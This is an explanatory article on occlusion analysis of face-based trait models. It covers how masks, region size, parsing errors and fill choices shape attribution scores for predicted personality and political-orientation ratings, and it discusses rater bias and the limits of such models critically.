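# Occlusion analysis of face-based trait models: which image regions drive the predicted scores

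## Trait models and the question occlusion asks

A trait model is a neural network that takes an image of a person and returns a score for a psychological or social trait, such as extraversion or political orientation. Occlusion analysis tests which parts of the image the score depends on. An analyst hides one part, runs the model again and attributes any change in the score to that part.

One model that researchers have examined this way predicts five personality scores, including extraversion, from the soundtrack and a single frame of a video of someone talking to a camera. The frame shows the speaker's face, but also their hair, their clothes and the room, so a high extraversion score might come from the face or from the room behind it. In *Visualizing Apparent Personality Analysis with Deep Residual Networks*, Güçlütürk, Güçlü and colleagues tested this by covering parts of the frame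 with grey and running the network again with the same soundtrack.

In an invented example, the extraversion score is 0.62 for the full frame and 0.55 when grey covers the room, so the room's number is 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07. If covering the face instead lowers the score to 0.40, the face's number is 0.22, and the face contributes more than the room in this frame. In general, with f for the model, x for the image and x′ for the copy with a region hidden, the region's number is f(x) − f(x′). An attribution is a number for how much a part of the input contributed to a model's output, and occlusion is one of several ways to compute one. The hidden region can be an arbitrary square or a segment, which is a named region such as hair or background. Either way, the number applies to the region as a whole. Güçlütürk and colleagues warn that it doesn't identify which feature inside the region affected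 the score, so a large number for the mouth could come from a smile or from lipstick.

### The Big Five and the First Impressions clips

The five scores correspond to the dimensions of the Big Five, the dominant scheme for describing personality in psychology. Each dimension contrasts two sets of adjectives. The definitions in the table's middle column come from *First Impressions*, a survey of the field (Jacques Junior, Güçlütürk and colleagues, 2018). The last column gives the choice raters faced in the dataset behind the network above.

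| Trait | The contrast | What raters chose between |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | Imagination, curiosity and creativity against shallowness and imperceptiveness | Imaginative or practical |
| Conscientiousness | Organisation, thoroughness and reliability against carelessness and negligence | Organized or sloppy |
| Extraversion | Talkativeness, assertiveness and activity against silence, passivity and reserve | Friendly or reserved |
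| Agreeableness | Kindness, trust and warmth against hostility, selfishness and distrust | Authentic or self-interested |
| Neuroticism | Anxiety, moodiness and instability against emotional stability | Uneasy or comfortable |

That dataset is ChaLearn First Impressions, named after the organisation that released it for a competition in 2016, and much of the research on personality from video relies on it. To build it, Ponce-López, Chen and colleagues (2016, *ChaLearn LAP 2016*) downloaded 13,951 YouTube videos, favouring question-and-answer videos because these tend to show one person with a clear voice and a steady background. After several rounds of filtering, they had 10,000 clips of 15 seconds each, from 3,060 videos on 2,764 channels. Everyone speaks English to the camera. An automatic filter kept a clip only if 75% of its frames showed exactly one face with at least one visible eye,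 so a trait model trained on these clips nearly always has a face in its input, though the rooms vary freely.

Crowd workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied the labels. Each worker saw two clips side by side, imagined being a human resources specialist screening job candidates, and picked which speaker was friendlier, more organized and so on. This is much less than a personality assessment. A high "extraversion" score means that a speaker came across in 15 seconds as friendlier than the speakers in the paired clips. For neuroticism, the dataset scores "comfortable" as the high end, and only some later work flips the scale back, so a reader of any region score for neuroticism has to check which way it runs.

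To turn 321,684 such comparisons into scores, the team fitted a Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a standard method for ranking from pairwise contests. It gives each clip i a hidden score sᵢ and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring clip j to clip i is

P(j over i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sⱼ − sᵢ)).

The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, and these are then rescaled to between 0 and 1. Each clip appeared in about 64 comparisons on average, but only one worker judged any given pair, so agreement between raters can't be measured from the original data. Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining First Impressions*, therefore had 12 people judge the same 100 pairs. They measured the spread of the answers with entropy, where 0 means everyone chose alike. Average entropy ranged from 0.72 for conscientiousness to 0.85 for openness. The answers were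 more consistent than chance for every trait, but the raters still disagreed a lot.

The standard division puts 6,000 clips in the training set and 2,000 each in the validation and test sets. The competition's main measure was "accuracy", defined as 1 minus the average distance between predicted and actual scores. The network in the opening example reached 0.9109 and the competition winner 0.9129. These figures are less impressive than they look, because most clips have scores near the middle of the scale and always guessing the middle would also give high accuracy. *An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models* (Liao, Song and Gunes, 2022) lists a visual network with an accuracy of 0.88 whose predictions have no measurable agreement with the ratings.

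### Apparent and self-reported traits

The First Impressions labels are apparent traits, which observers attribute to a person. Other datasets use self-reported traits, which come from the person's own answers, typically on a questionnaire. In their survey, Jacques Junior and colleagues write behaviour as a function of the person and the situation, B = f(P, S), and apparent personality as a function of the person, the situation and the observer, A = f(P, S, O). Strictly, then, a speaker has a separate apparent extraversion for each viewer. Datasets merge these into a single number. The researchers criticise this because observers from different cultures, for example, may form different impressions.

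A model of apparent extraversion counts as correct when it matches the raters' judgments, even if those judgments are wrong about the speaker. If the raters were prejudiced, a correct model reproduces their prejudice. Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020) found evidence of such prejudice in *Person Perception Biases Exposed*. In the raw comparisons, raters judged women as open to experience more often than men, and older men as conscientious more often than younger men. Converting the comparisons into continuous scores widened the gender gaps, and a model trained on those scores is rated more accurate for reproducing them.

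Whether a model predicts apparent or self-reported traits also affects how to interpret its use of the background. The raters saw the room along with the speaker, and a wall of party photographs may well have influenced them, so a model of apparent extraversion that uses the wall could be doing exactly what it was trained to do. Self-reported scores come from a questionnaire that has no connection to the picture, so the wall can help predict them only if people who answer differently also film themselves in front of different walls.

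Neither self-reported nor apparent traits can simply be taken as the truth about someone. Researchers often call self-reported traits "real" or "true" personality, but Ponce-López and colleagues decided against using personality tests for their dataset, partly because they judged the results biased and variable. Apparent traits are also worth studying for their own sake because they strongly influence how other people treat someone, even though, as *Background Hardly Matters* (2019) points out, they need not match the person's actual traits.

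Apparent traits are also far easier to predict. Liao and colleagues trained the same set of networks on both kinds of label and measured agreement using the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predictions equal the labels and about 0 when the two are unrelated. The best network averaged 0.63 across the five apparent traits, but no network averaged as much as 0.18 on self-reported traits. Some of this gap probably comes from the data, because the apparent ratings cover thousands of YouTube speakers, while the self-reports cover 147 volunteers who talked and played games in pairs.

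Self-reported traits are hard to predict from faces even with a large dataset. *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020) used questionnaires and photographs from 12,447 volunteers, and its predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at between 0.14 and 0.36, depending on trait and gender. At the average correlation of 0.24, the model puts two random people in the right order 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An occlusion analysis of a weak model still produces a number for every region. Those numbers measure how much each region changes the predicted score, even if that score barely tracks the trait.

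*OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit with separate functions for apparent and "real" personality. The distinction is easy to lose outside the laboratory, for instance when economists use personality scores computed from faces in labour-market research.

### Two ways to build a trait model

The network in the opening example has one stream of 17 layers for the image, another for the sound, and a final layer that combines them. End-to-end training adjusted all of these together to bring the predictions closer to the ratings. The images were not cropped to the face, and the network received no information about where the face was. Any pixel that helped predict the ratings could therefore come to influence the score, including background pixels such as wallpaper.

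The other common design starts from a face-recognition network. In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, Kosinski (2021) cropped each photograph tightly around the face and passed the result through VGGFace2, a network that other researchers had trained on over 3.3 million facial images. VGGFace2 converts a face into a list of 2,048 numbers, called a face descriptor. Software normally compares two descriptors to decide whether they belong to the same person. Kosinski instead used them as inputs to a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weights the numbers and returns a probability. The regression was the only part fitted to people's self-reported political orientation. Kachur and colleagues used the same arrangement for the Big Five, with a descriptor of 128 numbers and a small second network in place of the regression.

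In this design, hiding a region affects the score through the descriptor. The regression computes the log-odds as w·d(x) plus a constant, where d(x) is the descriptor of image x and w is the vector of regression weights. Hiding a region therefore changes the log-odds by w·(d(x) − d(x′)), where x′ is the image with that region hidden. A region gets a large attribution only if hiding it changes the descriptor in a direction to which the regression gives weight. The tight crop removes most of the room before the analysis begins, so the room can have little influence on the score. Lighting, make-up, expression and the angle of the head can still affect it.

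Some models fall between the two designs. The winners of the 2016 competition retrained a face recognition network on First Impressions and, unlike most of the other teams, did not separate the face from its surroundings.

### Use, information and cause

"Does the room matter?" can mean at least three things: whether the model uses the room, whether the room contains information about the trait, and whether anything in the room causes the trait. Occlusion addresses only the first. In the wider attribution literature, *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes whether a feature is associated with an outcome, adds information beyond other variables, improves prediction, changes a fitted model's output, or has a causal effect. It warns against treating methods as interchangeable unless they target the same property.

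Accurate predictions do not show what a model uses to make them. In *Perception or Prejudice*, Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 27 multimodal language models, general-purpose models that accept video as well as text. They asked the models for Big Five ratings of 1,104 First Impressions clips, then for answers to multiple-choice questions about cues in the clips, such as when a telling expression occurred. Across the models, 51% of the correct ratings came without adequate answers about the cues. Kang and colleagues call this prejudice, which seems to be a stronger claim than the test supports. A model could rely on a smile and still fail to identify when it appeared, or identify the time correctly without having used the smile for the rating. Hiding the smile and asking for the rating again would be a more direct test, though the patch that covers it is also new input with its own effects.

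A model may not use a region that carries information about the rating, and it may use a region that carries none on its own. For example, a model that receives only cropped faces cannot use the room, even if the room would help predict the rating. For the second case, suppose raters give lower scores to people with flushed faces, and the redness of a face in the video is the flush plus the tint of the lamp, while the redness of the wall is the tint alone. A good model will subtract the wall's redness from the face's to recover the flush. If the tint is unrelated to who is flushed, the wall alone carries no information about the rating. Hiding the wall still changes the score, so it gets an attribution that may be large.

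People who read attribution maps tend to overlook this possibility. According to *Feature salience* (2026), developers and users of popular methods commonly assume that strongly highlighted parts of an image must be informative for the task. The paper traces part of the appeal to a well-known case in which a map for telling cars from horses highlighted a photographer's watermark that did turn out to be specific to one class. But someone had to establish separately that the watermark was class-specific. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that whether an analyst needs to know what the model relied on or what is informative depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what drove the lender's model, whereas a biologist studying gene activity wants to know which genes carry the signal, whatever a particular model does with them.

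Occlusion cannot show why a region of the face predicts a trait, because different causes can produce the same pixels. Kachur and colleagues list several ways a face and a personality might become linked, including genes and hormones that affect both, other people's reactions to the face, and habitual expressions that leave marks on it. They add that choosing a photograph of oneself is also a behaviour, which affects the lighting, hairstyle and angle, and that they cannot separate those choices from the shape of the face with their data. Kosinski similarly concedes that a model's ability to predict political orientation from photographs does not imply that liberals and conservatives have innately different faces.

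Apparent traits also raise a causal question about the raters, which is what in the clip led them to choose one speaker over the other. The model's attributions are not enough to answer it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that published papers have used attributions to claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon", a claim that no standard attribution method supports without strong assumptions about how the data arose. If covering a bookcase with grey lowers the predicted conscientiousness score, the network responds to that part of the frame. Testing whether the bookcase impressed the raters requires showing raters the clip with and without it.

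## Hiding squares and hiding segments

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much a predicted conscientiousness score depends on a bookcase behind the speaker. Occlusion takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the original image x and note the score, f(x).
2. Build a mask for the region R. The mask is a grid the size of the image, with a 1 at each pixel inside the region and a 0 everywhere else.
3. Copy the image and replace every pixel that has a 1 in the mask with a fill, such as grey.
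4. Run the model on the copy to get a second score, f(x with R hidden).
5. Record the difference, a(R) = f(x) − f(x with R hidden).

The model's weights and any other input, such as the soundtrack, stay the same between the two runs, so only the replaced pixels can account for the difference. The result is still somewhat ambiguous, since the score may move because a grey rectangle makes the image look unnatural, as Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023) point out in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*.

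With the subtraction in this order, a positive number means that hiding the region lowers the score, as covering the room did in the earlier example. If covering the bookcase with grey raises the score from 0.58 to 0.61, the bookcase gets −0.03. A negative number also indicates influence, because the model gives this speaker a lower score with the bookcase than with a grey patch in its place. Only a number near zero suggests that the region makes little difference.

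*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the same subtraction for networks that name the object in a picture. The paper suggests that a region with a negative number may contain something the network confuses with that object, as when hiding a dog makes "tiger cat" more likely. Trait scores usually have no such rival categories. Some papers report the effect of covering a region instead of the region's contribution, so "covering the hair increased extraversion" corresponds to a negative number here.

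In their first experiment, Güçlütürk and colleagues discarded the sign of each change by combining the changes in all five personality scores into one distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If hiding a patch changes extraversion by 0.03 and agreeableness by −0.04 and leaves the other three alone, the distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. A bright spot on the resulting map shows that hiding that place changed at least one score, but not which score or in which direction.

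### The sliding grey square

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) made the method well known. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to find out whether an image classifier locates the object it names or relies on the surroundings, so they moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label.

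Strong activity inside a network is a poor guide to what determines its output, so it helps to measure the output directly. In a second photograph, of a car, the strongest pattern of activity in one of the network's later layers corresponded to lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct label depended most on the wheel. In a third photograph, the strongest activity corresponded to people's faces, while the label depended on a dog.

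The square usually moves from left to right and top to bottom in steps of a fixed length, as Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) describe in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*. The score differences at all the positions form a heat map. Grün and colleagues' software lets the user set the size of the square and the length of the step separately, and both affect the map.

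Selvaraju and colleagues made maps of the same cat with squares 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide, and judged 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, a 35-pixel square covers 2.4% of the area, a 10-pixel square 0.2% and a 90-pixel square 16%. Their judgment was about how the map looks and doesn't establish that 35 pixels gives the most accurate account of the model. A face that fills less of the frame than the cat did might need a different size.

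A large square blurs the map because it affects the score whenever it overlaps anything the model uses. If a model responds only to a mouth 20 pixels wide, a square k pixels wide can change the score from any position within a band 20 + k pixels across. The mouth then appears up to 30 pixels wide on a map made with 10-pixel squares, 55 with 35-pixel squares and 110 with 90-pixel squares. A reader could easily conclude from the map made with 90-pixel squares that the model relies on the cheeks and chin.

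Small squares can instead understate a region's importance. A 10-pixel square covers at most half of that mouth. If the model can recognise a smile from either half, the score hardly changes wherever the square is placed, and the mouth could be almost invisible on the map even if it matters a great deal.

The step between squares determines how densely the map samples the image. Güçlütürk and colleagues centred 10-pixel squares on every fourth pixel in each direction, so neighbouring squares overlapped by 60% and about six squares covered each pixel. A step longer than the square would leave strips of the image uncovered. Halving the step gives a finer map but quadruples the number of model runs.

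Hiding squares takes far more runs of the network than hiding segments. In *Deep Impression*, Güçlütürk, Güçlü and colleagues (2016) resized the clips to 456 by 256 pixels for this network. If the analysis used the whole frame, moving the square four pixels at a time gives 114 × 64 = 7,296 positions, each needing its own run, plus one run for the original frame. Hiding six segments in turn takes seven runs, including the original. Each run produces all five personality scores, so covering every trait takes no extra runs.

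| | Sliding 10-pixel square, step of 4 | Six segments |
|---|---|---|
| Runs for one frame | 7,297 | 7 |
| Runs for one frame from each of 2,000 test clips | 14.6 million | 14,000 |
| Approximate time for the 2,000 frames | 29 hours | Under 2 minutes |

The times are rough estimates based on *Deep Impression*, which reports that one chip of an Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics card takes 2.7 seconds to process a clip, or about 7 milliseconds for each of its 375 frames. They leave out the time to find the segments. Newer hardware is much faster, but the sliding square still needs about a thousand times as many runs as the segments do.

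Besides reducing computation, segments let an analyst summarise many images, because they correspond from one person to the next. Güçlütürk and colleagues found that the most influential part of the face varied substantially from frame to frame. Averaging the maps wouldn't reveal a pattern, because the same pixel position can fall on one speaker's mouth and on the wall behind another.

In a small experiment, Zeiler and Fergus had already hidden the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs and checked whether the network's internal features changed in the same direction across photographs. In the fifth of the network's eight layers, the measure of disagreement was between 0.067 and 0.079 for the eyes and nose, against 0.107 for random patches. By the seventh layer the gap had nearly vanished, with 0.068 to 0.069 for the eyes and nose and 0.073 for random patches.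 Hiding the same part can therefore affect different images in similar ways early in a network without having a consistent effect near its output.

### From pixel labels to masks

Face parsing finds the same parts in thousands of photographs by using a separate network to label every pixel as skin, hair, nose, background and so on. Güçlütürk and colleagues probably used the parser that Güçlü, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2017) describe in *End-to-end semantic face segmentation with conditional random fields*. This parser first locates 68 landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, and joins them into a rough outline of each part. It then rotates, shifts and scales the face to match a template and refines the rough labels pixel by pixel.

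The refinement looks for a set of labels with a low total cost,

E = Σᵢ ψᵤ(lᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ ψₚ(lᵢ, lⱼ).

Here lᵢ is the label of pixel i. The first sum adds up how badly each label fits the image at that pixel, and the second adds a penalty for each pair of labels on adjacent pixels. A single "hair" pixel in the middle of a cheek gets a high penalty because its label differs from those of all its neighbours, even if its colour resembles hair. The network learns both terms from labelled faces and updates its predicted labels five times. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the parser's output from the reference labels, which pushes the parser towards face shapes that look plausible as a whole.

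To turn labels into a mask, the analyst chooses one or more labels and puts a 1 at every pixel that carries any of them. Güçlütürk and colleagues, for instance, combined the labels for both eyes and both eyebrows to hide the eye region.

The main advantage of hiding segments is that each score belongs to a named region. Almost everyone has a hair score, for example, so an analyst can average hair scores over thousands of images even if the hair is in a different place in each. The disadvantage is that some detail is lost. If a speaker's eyes raise the predicted score by 0.05 and their eyebrows lower it by 0.05, the combined eye region may score zero, although a sliding square of a suitable size would pick up both effects. A segment's score also does not show which feature inside it matters, as with the smile and the lipstick, so *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) supplements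 its region scores with the highest-scoring image patches in each region.

A cruder way to obtain named regions is to draw boxes around landmarks. Mahbub, Sarkar and Chellappa (2018), in *Segment-based Methods for Facial Attribute Detection from Partial Faces*, use 21 landmarks to define 14 boxes, such as the nose, the pair of eyes and the upper half of the face. They designed the boxes to recognise attributes in partly hidden faces, but the same boxes could serve as masks. A box around the nose also includes some cheek, and several boxes overlap, so their scores can't be treated as separate parts of a total.

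### Misplaced boundaries and mixed categories

Any parsing error carries over into the region scores. Hair is especially difficult to label because it has fuzzy edges and is often similar in colour to the background. On Helen, a standard collection of labelled faces, Güçlü and colleagues' parser labelled 81% of hair pixels correctly and assigned another 16% to the background. Suppose a speaker's hair contributes 0.10 to a score, spread evenly over its pixels. At those rates, hiding the region labelled "hair" would capture only 0.081 of that contribution, and hiding the region labelled "background" would wrongly attribute 0.016 of it to the background.

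Some of that error may come from the reference labels. An automatic procedure marked the hair in Helen, whereas people labelled small patches of similar pixels in Part Labels, the other collection the researchers used. On Part Labels, the parser assigned only 6% of hair pixels to the background.

Newer parsers are better with hair. *SegFace* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2024) measures accuracy with the F1 score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and reference regions, divided by the sum of their two areas and scaled so that a perfect match scores 100. On CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits, the network scored 96.0 for hair and 89.8 for clothing, but 75.1 for earrings and 63.4 for necklaces, which are small and absent from most of the photographs. An occlusion score for necklaces would be much less trustworthy than one for hair. Accuracy could also be lower on frames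 from home-made videos with poor lighting or a hand in front of the face than on these portraits.

Even recent face parsers can misplace boundaries. *Mask-Guided Multi-Task Network for Face Attribute Recognition* (2026) reports an average F1 score of 89 for a parser that still occasionally has trouble with eyebrows and edges. Another network supplied the reference labels in that test, so an error that both networks make would go unnoticed. Boundary errors matter most for thin or small parts. A two-pixel shift barely changes the mask for a forehead but can miss much of an eyebrow.

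Even a perfect parser can produce misleading regions if its categories combine different things. "Hair" includes beards in the Part Labels dataset but not in Helen, so retraining a parser on one instead of the other could change a bearded man's hair score without any change in the trait model. The broadest category is usually the background. In Güçlütürk and colleagues' six-segment analysis, it includes everything outside the face and hair, such as clothes, hands and arms. A high background score could therefore reflect a suit, a gesture or a bookcase, so it does not by itself show that the room affected the prediction.

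A parser can separate clothing from the room only if its training data has a label for clothing. According to *DisFaceRep* (2025), CelebAMask-HQ has 19 labels, including one for clothing, while LaPa, another standard dataset, has 11, none of them for clothing. Neither has a label for hands or arms. For trait models that take in more than the face, an analyst would need a whole-body parser to separate a speaker's gestures from the wall behind them.

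### What the outline gives away

A grey mask that follows the edge of someone's hair exactly hides the hair's colour and texture, but its outline still shows how long the hair is. Similarly, a grey patch over the whole face leaves the width of the jaw visible. If a trait model relies on hair length, hiding the hair this way may change its score very little, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that hair is unimportant.

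A network could quite plausibly use such outlines. Grün and colleagues note that image networks are very sensitive to edges, and a flat grey patch has a strong edge all the way round. A silhouette can also carry information relevant to traits. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) measured the fullness of hairstyles by counting the pixels that a parser labelled as hair. The count contains no colour or texture information, yet it differs strongly between women and men. A model whose scores depend on gender could therefore recover some gender information from the shape of the grey patch.

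An analyst could test how much a model relies on outlines by painting hair-shaped grey patches of different lengths onto one image and checking whether the score changes. Enlarging the mask into a rectangle would hide the outline, but it would also cover parts of the forehead, neck and wall, so a change in the score could not be attributed to the hair alone.

### Regions of unequal size

Bhatta and colleagues' pixel counts also show how much the size of a segment varies between people. They used face crops of 112 by 112 pixels, mostly from MORPH, a large collection of mugshot-style photographs. Hair commonly filled 40% to 50% of the crop for white women. The distribution for white men had its main peak below 20%, with a separate spike at zero for bald men. Black women's hair varied more, spreading fairly evenly between 10% and 50%. In a second set of photographs, taken at the researchers'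 university, the peak was slightly above 20% for men and between 35% and 45% for women.

A larger region tends to get a larger score because hiding it removes more information and puts more fill into the image. The network's design can also contribute. In *Deep Impression*, Güçlütürk and colleagues average the final image features over all positions in the frame before computing the personality scores, so a region that covers more positions makes up more of the average.

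A simplified model gives a rough idea of how strong the effect could be. Suppose each hidden pixel p contributes cₚ to the score, so that a(R) is the sum of cₚ over the n pixels in the region. If the contributions are about equal, the total grows in proportion to n. If they are independent and scattered around zero, its typical size grows with √n. Hair that fills 45% of a 112 by 112 crop covers about 5,600 pixels, compared with 2,500 for hair that fills 20%. The larger region would then score 1.5 to 2.2 times as high, even if the model handled every hair pixel the same way. Real networks don't simply add up pixels, but an analyst who finds higher hair scores for women than for men should consider area before concluding that the model treats women's hair differently.

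One possible correction is to divide by area. *FaceX* does this with scores from Grad-CAM, a method that computes a heat map from the network's internal activity instead of hiding parts of the image. For each of 19 regions, Sarridis and colleagues add up the heat map values inside the region and divide by the number of pixels there. They then average over the images in which the region appears, so people without glasses don't lower the score for glasses.

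Occlusion scores can be divided by area in the same way, but the result measures the effect per pixel rather than the total effect. Suppose that hiding 5,600 pixels of hair changes a score by 0.12 and hiding 400 pixels of eyes changes it by 0.04. The hair has three times the total effect, while the eyes have almost five times the effect per pixel. The total shows how much the score changes when the whole region is hidden. The effect per pixel is more useful for finding small areas with a concentrated influence, but it favors small regions whenever the effect grows more slowly than the area. An analyst can also compare the effect of hiding each region with that of hiding a meaningless patch of the same size.

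Another option, when comparing groups of people, is to match the regions before computing any scores. Bhatta and colleagues did this to find out whether hairstyles explain why face recognition software makes more errors with women. They paired each woman's photograph with the man's photograph whose hair region overlapped most with hers, and kept the pair only if the overlap was more than 80% of the area the two regions covered together. They left out bald people and anyone with facial hair. Pairs like these would let an analyst compare hair scores without a large difference in area or outline, but they are hard to find. Only 684 pairs remained from 10,941 photographs of white women in MORPH.

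## What replaces the hidden pixels

The score depends on the fill as well as on the size and outline of the hidden hair region. A fill may leave traces of the hair, and it may change the score for reasons unrelated to hair.

### Why an analyst can't simply delete pixels

The trait models described so far mostly use convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image. At each position it computes

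y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are the pixel values under the grid, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant. The sum needs a number for every pixel. Zero comes closest to deletion because it cancels that pixel's term, but the constant remains, and the layer may respond strongly to the edge where zeros meet visible pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, see no clear justification for treating black, or any other common fill, as a good stand-in for absence.

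Pixels set to zero aren't always black. Many networks first subtract the average colour of their training images, so a zero written in after that step stands for the average colour. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, that colour is a mid-grey (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019, *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*). A zero written in before the subtraction is black.

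### What each fill leaves and adds

| Fill | What it can leave behind | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or the dataset's mean colour | The outline, and the content too if it had nearly the same colour | A flat patch with sharp edges |
| The region's own mean colour | The outline and the average colour | A flat patch |
| Blur | Colours and coarse shapes | Unnatural smoothness |
| Random noise | The outline | A texture that photographs rarely contain |
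| Generated content | Anything the generator can infer from the surroundings | New features, such as a different hairstyle |
| Dropped patches (vision transformers only) | The position of the gap | No pixels, but the gap may extend beyond the region |

Agarwal and Nguyen compared four of these fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They outlined each bird with a segmentation network, filled the outline and used a classifier to identify the species. The classifier was right for 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% with the bird blurred, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with generated content and 4.4% with noise. Guessing would give about 0.1%. These percentages don't rank the fills from worst to best, because some of the correct answers may come from the habitat around the bird, which every fill left unchanged, and noise may have the lowest figure because it disrupts the classifier more, without hiding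 more of the bird.

Blurring clearly leaves a lot of information in the image. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred whole images, the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. Blurred hair would probably keep its colour and approximate length, so a low score for hair with this fill could mean that the model uses exactly those two properties.

"Mean colour" can be the average over the whole dataset or over the hidden region alone, and the region's own average hides less. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that filling each segment with its own mean colour changes a classifier's output less than filling all segments with any single colour. The gap widens when the segments are small and numerous, because small segments are more uniform. Hair and skin are also fairly uniform, so a patch in the average colour of someone's hair still shows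 whether the person is blond.

Generated content comes from an inpainter, a second network that fills a gap with something that plausibly fits the surroundings. This avoids grey patches and hard edges, but the most plausible content may be what the analyst wanted to remove. If the hidden part is a dog's snout, the inpainter may well draw another snout, as Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) point out in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Inpainters are also better at replacing objects than surroundings. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird and had the background filled in, feathers and beaks appeared in the background. Occluding the room behind a speaker could cause the same problem.

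If the face is hidden, an inpainter would presumably draw another face, whose expression would also affect the extraversion score. The difference in scores then compares the speaker's face with one invented face. Averaging over many invented faces gives a steadier comparison with the faces the inpainter typically draws in that setting, but takes longer. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter takes about 0.2 seconds per image. Filling six segments in each of 2,000 frames would take 40 minutes, and doing so 20 times would take more than 13 hours.

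*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) compares a fixed colour, a linear interpolation with added noise and a generative network. It chooses the interpolation, which gives blurrier images than the generative network but is more stable.

With a vision transformer, an analyst can delete the hidden region instead of filling it with other pixels. The model cuts the image into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 squares. It turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so the analyst can drop those that cover the hidden region. Segment outlines rarely follow the grid, and Jain and colleagues drop every token that touches the region, so hiding hair this way would also remove strips of forehead and background.

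For convolutional networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi propose an approximation called layer masking. At each layer, it extends the visible part a few pixels into the hidden part, using averages of neighbouring values to avoid a sharp edge, and discards results that depend only on hidden pixels. In the many networks that end by averaging their features over all positions, it also divides that average by the visible share of the image. This correction could matter for Güçlütürk and colleagues' personality network, which averages in this way, because if grey covers 45% of the frame, roughly 45% of the average comes from grey. Like dropping tokens, layer masking requires access to the inside of the network, whereas replacing pixels only requires the ability to run it.

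### Missingness bias

One of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples shows how much the fill alone can change a score. For a photograph of a freight car, a classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car reduced this to 0.391. Greying out parts of the background instead, with the car still present, reduced it to 0.003. If the drop in probability measured importance, the background would be almost twice as important as the covered part of the car. Rails may help to identify a freight car, but a more likely explanation is that the classifier had never encountered anything like the second image.

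Jain and colleagues call this kind of distortion missingness bias. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. They removed 16-pixel squares step by step from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacking out the squares for ResNet-50 and dropping their tokens for ViT-S. They removed the squares in random order, then most relevant first, then least relevant first.

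When half of each image was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph covered in black squares somewhat resembles. Its predictions often changed even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first, and once a quarter of an image was gone, the new predictions had little to do with the original ones. ViT-S's predictions changed much later, and usually to a related class.

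The comparison changes both the type of network and the method of removal. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with blacked-out squares. These caused far less bias in ViT-S than in ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens reduced it further, so part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself. Changing the fill helped ResNet-50 less. The dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave results similar to black. Blur caused less bias, but people could still roughly recognise the blurred images.

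The bias also affects explanations. LIME, a popular attribution method, hides many random combinations of regions and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which regions are visible. A region's weight in that model is its importance. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the most important regions for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the agreement was barely better than between random explanations. LIME hides many regions at once, so hiding a single small segment such as the eyes may be less sensitive to colour. This reasoning does not apply to hiding the face or the background, which can be half of the frame.

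Another experiment is more relevant to trait models because it removes people. Jain and colleagues trained both types of network to list the objects in a photograph, then removed the people from 21,634 images, except where they overlapped with other objects. The lists of other objects changed more for ResNet-50 than for ViT-S. Some change is reasonable, since a person in a photograph makes certain objects more likely, but both networks had the same people removed from their images.

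Retraining largely removed the problem. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half of the squares blacked out at random, it kept its answers much longer under masking, and LIME's explanations of it became clearly better than random ones. But the retrained network is a different model, which may rely on different regions. An explanation of it doesn't necessarily apply to the model that the analyst set out to study. (Training a new model on masked images is more useful for measuring how much information the visible part contains.)

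In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared two versions of ResNet-50 that had been trained differently. One quickly lost confidence when flat patches of colour covered parts of the image, while the other, trained on heavily altered images, remained confident even when patches covered much of it. The effect of a fill depends on the images the model was trained on, so an analyst can't judge a fill just by how natural it looks.

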